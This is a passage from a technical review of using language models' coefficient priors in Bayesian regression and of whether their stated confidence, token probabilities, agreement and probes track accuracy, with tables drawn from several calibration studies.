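The analyst doesn't know δ, but the data contain information about it. The method tries different values of τ and chooses the one with the highest marginal likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. With uncorrelated features, the solution is

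τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's means) − σ²/n,

or zero if this is negative. The term σ²/n is the gap that noise alone would produce. With 20 observations and σ² = 0.7, it is 0.035. If the average squared gap is 0.07, half of it is noise, and the posterior mean lies midway between the model's mean and the data's estimate. If the average is 0.35, the data get 90% of the weight. If it is below 0.035, the model's means get all of it.

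With at least five uncorrelated features, this method is better on average than using the data alone, whatever the true coefficients. It isn't guaranteed to do better than a prior centred on zero. It also needs several coefficients, because a single gap is too noisy to show how far to trust the model, so it can't determine how far to trust the model's probability for a single event. That still requires past questions.

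A more cautious option is a robust mixture, which combines a prior centred on the model's means with a vague prior centred on zero. Updating on the observed data increases the weight of whichever prior made those data more probable.

In principle, the stated standard deviation is also evidence. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (Lindley, 1983) considers how to use people's standard deviations as well as their means. But models' standard deviations are hard to learn from because their calibration is so inconsistent. In Zou and Liu's tests, the models' 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the model and the data set. Hobor and colleagues also found low coverage for other quantities.

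### Where the model's means helped and hurt

The table shows root-mean-square prediction errors after 20 observations (lower is better). The means come from Claude Opus 4.7, except those for the New York data, which come from the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Data set | Best prior without the model | Model's means and stated scale | Model's means, scale set by data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
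| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.019 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 2.171 |

The means reduced the error by 5.8% on the New York data. On the real California data, the error was 25% higher because of a few extreme houses. For houses within the range of the training data, the prior with the stated scale performed best. The benefits disappeared as data accumulated. On the New York data, the improvement was 2.2% after 50 observations and gone after 100.

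In all four rows, the stated scale did slightly better than the one set by the data. But discarding the stated scale protects against bad means. Zou and Liu tested this with simulated data whose true coefficients were random, so the model's means were bound to be wrong. Compared with a standard normal prior, the model's full prior worsened the log score by 0.095. Letting the data set the scale cut the harm to 0.023, and the robust mixture cut it to 0.010. The standard normal prior was unusually good here because its width roughly suited the random coefficients. Compared with a prior twice as wide, only the full prior, which uses the stated scale, did any harm.

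The broadest test used 18 other data sets, which Zou and Liu selected by a rule they had written in advance. Using means from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with its stated scale, they found a clear improvement on six data sets and an error more than 5% higher on four. The other eight were between 1.2% better and 3.7% worse. These are the changes in error for the ten with larger effects, again after 20 observations and compared with the best prior without the model:

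| Data set | Stated scale | Scale set by data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% |
| Concrete strength | −4.7% | −8.5% |
| BNG-pharynx (simulated) | −2.9% | +4.4% |
| Bike sharing | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Auction verification | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Istanbul Stock Exchange | −1.7% | −0.7% |
| Votes cast (space_ga) | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| BNG-echoMonths (simulated) | +14.1% | +8.5% |
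| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% |
| Pollen (simulated) | +57.4% | +1.9% |

Using the data to choose the scale reduced all four of the large harms, but also most of the gains. With the stated scale, the error averaged 4.8% higher than the best alternative's across all 18 data sets. With the scale chosen from the data, it averaged 0.9% higher. This is a demanding comparison, because an analyst wouldn't know in advance which alternative would be best. Against a standard normal prior, which Capstick and colleagues used for comparison, the model's full prior did better on 14 of the 18 data sets. So much of the apparent benefit of language model priors can come from comparing them with a weak alternative.

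Zou and Liu also tested a yes-or-no rule, which accepts the model's prior if its means are closer to the data's estimates than zero is. The rule accepted the harmful air quality prior every time. In the worst case, its error was 13.9% higher than that from choosing the better of the model's prior and the standard normal one, compared with 7.5% for the robust mixture. Partly trusting the model therefore seems safer than either accepting or rejecting its prior outright.

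Predictions improved, but the posteriors were often overconfident. On the four data sets in the first table, 90% intervals for the coefficients contained the true value 60–81% of the time with the model's own scale, 33–71% with the scale set by the data, and 90–94% with a standard normal prior. One likely reason for the overconfidence is that the method uses the same data twice, first to choose the scale and then to update, and treats the chosen scale as known. Analysts who need reliable uncertainty estimates as well as predictions should therefore be wary of this method.

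### Knowledge, names and memory

A model might do well on a famous data set because it has seen the data or published results. To test this, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a standard normal prior every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems in the study. When the prompt forbade zero means, Gemini mostly gave the same pattern of signs (positive, negative, positive, negative) whatever the problem, and its signs were right 52% of the time. The useful information therefore came from the names and descriptions, but the test doesn't show whether the model remembered the results or worked them out.

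The model couldn't have remembered the individual New York sales, because all 1,434 homes were sold between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after its training data ended. It could still have remembered general relationships, such as the effect of floor area on price, but a prior is meant to use such knowledge. Three problems from physics and economics, including one about the loss of pressure in a pipe, tested whether the model could derive coefficients that it couldn't have read. The prompts described each situation without giving the formula. The model got the sign right for every variable that mattered and gave exactly zero for every variable that didn't, but its magnitudes were inaccurate.

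Much of the error in magnitude arose because the models mostly described each feature's effect on its own, while a regression coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. For example, homes with more bathrooms sell for more, but largely because they are bigger, so the coefficient for bathrooms should be much smaller once floor area is in the regression. On the partly simulated California data, this difference accounted for 97% of the squared error in Gemini's means. Explaining the distinction in the prompt and supplying the correlations between features hardly helped.

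### Why repeated answers are not independent witnesses

If one answer from a language model is weak evidence, asking twenty times doesn't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence. Lindley and colleagues explain that repeated questioning doesn't work with a person, who remembers earlier answers. A language model doesn't remember its answers from separate conversations, but they aren't independent because they all come from the same training.

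Zou and Liu's pooling theorem describes how pooling answers can go wrong. Suppose K answers each give a normal distribution with variance s². If their errors are independent and the analyst has no other information, multiplying the distributions gives the exact posterior, with variance s²/K. But if all the answers share a fixed error, the pooled mean settles on the wrong value as K grows while the variance keeps shrinking, so the chance that the pooled interval contains the truth falls towards zero.

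Suppose every answer puts a coefficient about 0.3 too high, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After one answer, the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Multiplying 20 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.045, so the true value is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

The measured errors are close to this worst case. Their average correlations were 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies, except on one data set, where the correlation between the two companies' models was 0.89. If 20 estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.95, averaging them reduces the variance by less than 5%, which makes them worth about 1.05 independent estimates. The averaged means of 20 real answers from Gemini were no closer to the truth than a single answer. When Zou and Liu multiplied the distributions, the coverage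 of 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data and from 42% to zero on the partly simulated California data.

AutoElicit avoids this false precision because it mixes the distributions instead of multiplying them. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means, so it doesn't shrink as answers accumulate. But averaging 60 answers to 20 paraphrased prompts left the means about as far from the truth as before.

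Using models from several companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Zou and Liu tried a pool that allows for a separate bias in each model, so that repeated answers from one model can't reduce the uncertainty below a certain level. This pool still can't detect a bias that all the models share. Their evidence on this point is limited because they compared only one frontier model with other models and did not measure correlations between frontier models. Until someone measures those correlations, an analyst should treat a panel of language models as little more than one source of evidence, and use data on the problem itself to decide how much to trust it.

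## The case that stated confidence does not measure the model's uncertainty

A language model writes its confidence the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by choosing each piece of text according to patterns it learned in training. A figure of "90%" may therefore reflect little more than what people tend to write after that kind of answer. Some researchers conclude that the number doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. They accept that a correction can make these numbers right on average, but argue that the corrected number may still carry almost no information about a particular case.

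Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often those people are right. All three have ties to a company that promotes a rival kind of model, trained on numerical records. The confidence levels that models state fit this account. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that they cluster on a few round numbers and stay near the top of the scale, even when the prompt sets the scale at 60 to 100. Wang and colleagues found that three recent small models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their answers to mathematics problems.

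Good calibration doesn't rule out this fault, as Ann's constant 50% showed. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with two other signals on 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models answered 28% correctly. One was a probe of the models' internal activity, and the other was agreement among ten answers to the same question. These are the results after calibration:

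| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten question groups, it never rose above 50%. But its resolution was half that of agreement, so it was the least useful of the three measures for telling right answers from wrong ones.

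### One probability for two coins

Even a perfect forecaster can't express both chance and ignorance in one probability, as the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias showed earlier. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the unknown coin, the two differ in almost everything except the probability for the next toss:

| | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 50% | 50% |
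| Probability of heads after one head | 50% | 67% |
| Probability of heads after ten heads | 50% | 92% |
| Chance of calling a toss correctly after learning the bias | 50% | 75% |

A forecast for one toss can't distinguish these two states of knowledge, but a forecast for two tosses can, because

P(two heads) = P(heads)² + variance of the unknown chance.

The probability of two heads is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for the unknown coin. An analyst could therefore ask a model for this probability, or for a full distribution. Sceptics reply that the model would then be generating more text, which needs its own test.

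The meaning of a stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a number given before the model starts reasoning estimates its chance of solving the problem, while a number given afterwards estimates the chance that one particular answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the later number usually predicts correctness somewhat better, especially in mathematics.

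### What the models' internals show

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for accuracy and stated confidence inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. They asked whether accuracy and stated confidence rise in the same direction in that space.

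1. To measure accuracy, they had the model answer each question 50 times and counted the right answers.
2. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of a prompt that asked only for a solution, and fitted a linear regression to predict accuracy from it.
3. They fitted another regression to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem.
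4. They compared the weights of the two regressions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the regressions explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two regressions' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

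This geometry is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Two regressions with perpendicular weights can also make similar predictions if the internal values they use are correlated. Miao and Ungar partly address this concern by comparing ten directions for each quantity, which were also about as far apart as random ones. But when they instead defined each direction as the difference between the average internal states for high and low values, the similarity reached 0.26.

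When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took their measurements before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause.

They also changed stated confidence directly, using a technique called steering. For each question, they varied the prompt to get confident and unconfident ratings, then subtracted the model's average internal state for the unconfident ratings from its average for the confident ones. Adding this difference to the model's internal state raised its stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. On mathematics problems, Llama's average rating ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on how much they added or subtracted.

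Finally, they used the accuracy regression to choose how much to steer the model on each mathematics problem. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But all the new information came from the regression, so an analyst with access to a model's internals could use the regression's estimate as the probability and ignore the model's stated confidence.

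Evidence from a larger model is more favorable to stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B forms its rating while it answers, before it has read the request for one, and stores it at the position just after the answer. Replacing the internal state there with the state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The internal state explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer explained only 10%.

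So the rating seems to reflect some evaluation of the answer, at least in that model, but the evaluation can still be poor. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for its word probabilities. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's internal state just before answering predicted its stated confidence fairly well but hardly predicted whether the answer would be right (AUROC 0.59), so even a faithful report of that state would be a weak guide to correctness.

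### Confidence that changes with the wording

If stated confidence measured a stable quantity, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose whether to answer or pass. In the answer-or-pass task, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. The rank correlations between the three were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

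With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet declined to answer in 27% of those 13,121. In each of these refusals, either the stated confidence or the decision must have been wrong. The low correlations partly reflect how rarely the models stated anything below 90%, which leaves little variation to correlate.

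Larger models' ratings change less when the request is reworded. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet two versions of a request for confidence on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the ratings. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same fixed answers to 99 trivia questions under equivalent prompts, and the ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Changes of this size can matter for Bayesian updating, because a move from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the prior odds. Ratings can also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), Claude's repeated ratings of a question had an average standard deviation of 2 points on one benchmark and 13 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

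A more serious problem is that some models' stated confidence hardly depends on the answer they are rating. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave small open models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right. The models were almost as confident in plausible wrong answers as in correct ones, and they tended to be more confident in wrong answers they would have given themselves. The confidence these models state seems to be largely a judgement about the question.

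### Base models and assistants

Early research was more encouraging, but it measured the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, not the confidence they stated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a similar result for the base model, which had learned only to continue text, but worse calibration after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

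Later evidence doesn't support the view that base models state their confidence accurately. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea". Post-training does seem to raise stated confidence, though. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the base versions of Qwen and Llama stated an average confidence of 45% to 67%, depending on the data set, while the post-trained versions stated about 88%.

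Researchers still disagree about which signal best reflects a model's uncertainty after post-training. Kim and Kang cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that favoured stated confidence over probabilities from repeated sampling, another that favoured word probabilities on less common questions, and a third that favoured agreement among answers.

### Token probabilities, agreement and probes

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The usual score for an answer is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.71. This score can be computed without asking the model how confident it is, but the token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

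Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang tested five models on four data sets, using token probabilities to score the same answers after different prompts. When the prompt was only the question, the average score was 0.15 and the AUROC was 0.57. With the prompt that had produced the answers, the average score was 0.73 and the AUROC was 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token probabilities with the first prompt and worse with the second. The choice of prompt clearly reversed the ranking in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and data set.

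An analyst can estimate confidence from the agreement among a model's repeated answers. This works with any model that can answer a question more than once. The analyst samples several answers with some randomness, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the share in the largest group, or the share that matches the original answer, as the confidence estimate. Ghosh and colleagues got their best Brier score with ten samples, at about ten times the cost.

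But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, all three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. The tests had too few errors and extra answers to settle which measure is better, but they count against assuming that agreement is always better.

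Probes can find information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, compared with 0.70 for the spread of the model's first-token probabilities and 0.81 for a probe. But training the probe requires questions with known answers, and it may learn which questions are hard rather than detect the model's uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the probes worked, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes in nine of eleven tests on factual questions.

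### Training with proper scores

The remaining option is to train the model to state better numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that the usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes guessing free. They subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

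p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward, correctness and the Brier penalty, are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, and an honest guess at 50% would score −0.25. The full reward gives them 0 and an expected 0.25. With a log penalty instead of the Brier penalty, the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher, because the honest guess would get an expected 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

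Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other data sets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
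| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The usual reward made calibration worse on the other data sets. The Brier penalty improved it a lot with almost no loss of accuracy, but the average error was still large, at 21 points. A probe trained on HotpotQA did much worse on the other data sets, with an ECE of 0.38.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the probabilities of the confidence tokens themselves. If the model gives probability wᵢ to writing the number i, the penalty is

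Σ wᵢ × (c − i/100)².

If the answer is wrong and the model had a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50", the penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. The expected penalty is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. After training on HotpotQA, the average ECE over five data sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, and from 0.38 to only 0.29 for Qwen.

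More recent work addresses the shortage of low-confidence examples in training data. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with confidence targets spread evenly over the range, and then applied five kinds of calibration reward. On general questions unlike the mathematics problems used in training, ECE was 0.24 to 0.48 without the first stage and 0.17 to 0.19 with it. The first stage also improved discrimination for all five rewards.

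Better discrimination between right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee meaningful percentages. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but the model then almost always stated 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%, so an analyst would still need a recalibration map. It also answered fewer questions correctly than before training.

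Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so even perfect training would leave the two coins at 50%.

### Does a thermometer need to understand heat?

Researchers who correct confidence against outcomes can reply that the only test of a confidence rating is whether it predicts which answers are right, even if it doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. Meyer and colleagues' results support this reply, since the ratings from two current models ranked right answers above wrong ones well, although the ratings may be no more than learned rhetoric.

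The reply works for decisions that depend on average accuracy over familiar questions. Suppose a company uses a model to answer thousands of routine customer queries and pays someone to check every answer with a corrected confidence below 80%. As long as new queries resemble the old ones, the company needs to know only how often answers at each confidence level are right, not why the model is unsure. It should also keep the prompt fixed, because the correction applies to one model with one prompt.

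The reply doesn't help an analyst decide how much weight a prior should have, because even a perfect record on single events would not show whether to use Beta(30, 20) or Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 0.6.

Stated confidence also doesn't help someone decide what to investigate. If a correct call on the next toss pays $100, learning the bias of the unknown coin is worth $25 on average, while investigating the fair coin is worth nothing. Someone who investigates whenever a model says 50% would pay to investigate both. Other signals may help, such as the variance that Dai and colleagues' calibrator learned, which tracked forecast errors better than stated confidence did.

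Predictions can still be used as the test in these cases, but they have to be about more than one event. An analyst could ask the model for the chance that a second component fails if the first one does, or for a revised failure rate after ten trials without a failure. The analyst could then compare the answers with what happens in many similar systems.

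## Are the models' errors regular enough to correct?

A recalibration map can correct only consistent errors. Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 98% of the time on one kind of question and 42% of the time on another. A global map, which takes only the stated confidence as input, applies the same correction to both.

The best it can do is to state the average rate, r̄. The error that remains, measured in Brier score, is

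remaining error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × (r − r̄)²,

where r is the share of right answers in each group. With equal numbers of the two kinds of question, r̄ is 70% and the remaining error is 0.28² = 0.078. That is a large amount, since Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts by only 0.017 in the tests described earlier. So the case for a simple correction depends on how much a model's errors vary between questions that get the same stated confidence.

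### Intervals that are too narrow

The models' most consistent error is stating intervals that are too narrow. Hobor and colleagues asked 400 questions, 100 each from a personality survey, a US health survey (NHANES), national health statistics, and Glassdoor job listings. They tested eleven models and ran the nine that could reason before answering at low, medium and high effort where possible. For every combination of model and effort, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More effort generally widened the intervals but didn't significantly improve coverage.

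Conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and data set, which shows that the error is regular within each one. But Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each combination, and the corrections differed a lot. Their formula extends the interval on each side of the estimate by q times its stated width, so their typical q of 2 to 5 makes it 4 to 10 times as wide, not two to five times as they describe. If the errors follow a normal distribution, intervals that need to be 4 times as wide would start with coverage of about 38%, and those that need to be 10 times as wide would start with about 16%, which fits the raw results.

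Widening every interval by the same factor would give poor results. Intervals widened by a factor of 4 when they need 10 would have coverage of about 57%. Intervals widened by a factor of 10 when they need 4 would have coverage of nearly 100%, but a normal prior based on one would have less than a sixth of the weight it should.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level does not replace widening its intervals. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and found that coverage often levelled off well below the target even as the requested confidence level rose.

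Even the direction of the error can change. When Renda and colleagues asked models for full distributions, the models were overconfident about company finances and health but underconfident about salaries on Glassdoor. Hobor and colleagues also used Glassdoor data but reported overconfidence in every subject. The two studies used different models, questions and answer formats, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model's stated range for a salary needs widening.

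### Low guesses for common health conditions

An interval can also be in the wrong place. On questions about percentages in the NHANES survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues think that models guess low on health statistics when their uncertainty is high. They also compared the models' estimates with a constant guess of 50%. The estimates were closer to the truth for 97.5% of conditions with a true value below 20%, but for only 57.8% of those above 50%. The medians are better evidence than this comparison, which exaggerates the contrast because 50% is often much closer to the truth for common conditions than for rare ones.

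A global map would correct this bias poorly, because adding 1.12 to the log-odds turns 18% into 40% but also turns a correct estimate of 5% into 14%. If the model's low estimates are informed for some conditions and defaults for others, the analyst needs to know which conditions are which. Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem either. It can widen an interval around 18% until it includes 40%, but the centre of the resulting prior is still 18%.

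The bias may not extend to other questions about health. Renda and colleagues used the same survey and found that models tended to guess too high. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distributions. Their questions included averages, such as average weight and total cholesterol, while the figures of 18.0% and 40.3% come only from questions about percentages.

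### Hard questions and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. Across six question sets, eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But on the two easiest sets, school science and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

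Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it tends to be too high wherever accuracy turns out to be low. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set in advance. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

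A global map can correct this kind of error. Platt scaling with a slope of 2.26 and an intercept of −0.76 turns 34.2% into 9.6% and 80.5% into 92.0%. It works because the models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough.

Those are averages over eleven models, and some models' confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A coefficient of 0 means confidence fell as fast as difficulty rose, and 1 means it didn't fall at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of almost exactly 1 and an average confidence of 80%, so no map could use its stated confidence to separate hard questions from easy ones. Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. About 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1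 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong signs of recall. The hard-easy effect remained when the team removed all answers with any sign of recall.

The effect is harder to correct when the questions come from different tests. These are Claude Sonnet 3.7's results on two sets of exam questions:

| Test | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading comprehension | 84% | 98% |
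| LSAT logical reasoning | 81% | 42% |

The model was far more accurate on the reading test than on the logic test, but its confidence was almost the same on both. Suppose an analyst has equal numbers of reading and logic questions and treats the two confidence levels as one. The best single correction lowers both levels to 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy then shrinks from 39 points to 28 on the logic questions but grows from 14 to 28 on the reading questions. The average squared gap falls only from 0.085 to 0.078, whereas a separate correction for each test would remove nearly all of it.

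Pooling the questions could easily hide the problem. Across the 173 reading questions and 86 logic questions the study kept, the model's average confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 79%, so it would look slightly overconfident and in little need of correction. The map that fits the LifeEval averages would do harm here, because it raises the model's 81% average confidence on the logic questions to over 92%.

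Difficulty has a similar effect on many models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for twelve models on standard and hard tasks. For all twelve, the gap was 12 to 40 points larger on the hard tasks. The Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident to 19.6 points overconfident. A correction that accounts for difficulty could therefore help a lot.

An analyst can't know how hard a new question is for a model until someone checks the answer, so the analyst has to use features that are visible in advance, such as the subject, the type of task or the language. Language can matter a lot. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on exam questions in African languages had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated.

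### Models that err in opposite directions

Some newer models are underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private questions of four types: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Its Brier score was 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident and scored 0.367, worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. A correction slope that improved one model's calibration would probably worsen the other's.

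OpenAI's o3 was also underconfident on four of Michael and colleagues' six sets of questions. Its stated confidence on those sets averaged 76% to 83%, but it was right 86% to 98% of the time. Even successive models from one company can differ greatly. In one set, the models stated their confidence in answers the researchers supplied, 52% of which were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence averaged 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%.

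Forecasting systems' errors show no common direction either. Pushing forecasts away from 50% helped Alur and colleagues' system but slightly worsened the averages in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' probabilities for football results and found no consistent bias, though averaging could have hidden opposite errors in the individual models. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result to which a model gave the highest probability happened in 73.1% of matches in the highest confidence group and 49.8% in the lowest. A map that used this rating as a second input might therefore improve forecasts that need no correction on average.

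How a model is asked for its confidence can reverse the direction of its error. Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with its answer. When they asked in a separate request for the probability that the answer was right, it gave 77.6% on average, although 90.9% of the answers were right. They also found that marking mistakes can look like overconfidence. Automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, about five points too low, mainly because it rejected correct answers worded differently from the answer key.

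### Confidence in "no" and the probability of "yes"

A misunderstanding of this kind may explain much of the overconfidence that Nel (2025) reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Nel tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all about events after the models' training ended. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE, at 0.395, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

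GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability that the event would happen. If so, the study counted "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast that the event would happen, when the model meant 5%. Three of the other models also answered "no" far more often than they gave numbers below 50%. Only Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best ECE (0.120), mostly followed the instruction to give the event's probability.

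The models were still overconfident, but by much less than their ECEs. A fairer measure of overconfidence is the gap between a model's average confidence in its chosen answer and its accuracy. The gap was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 14.8 for GPT-5.2, and 16 for Qwen3-235B, the largest.

A global map can also lose information, as GPT-5.2's results show. When the model gave 90% or more, only 34% of the events happened, compared with 43% when it gave between 50% and 60%. An increasing map fitted to these numbers would be almost flat at 40%, the base rate. But the events happened 62% of the time after the model answered "yes" and 34% after it answered "no". The analyst could recover this information by using the model's answer as an input to the map, or avoid the problem by checking that the answers and numbers agree before fitting it.

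### More reasoning is not a reliable cure

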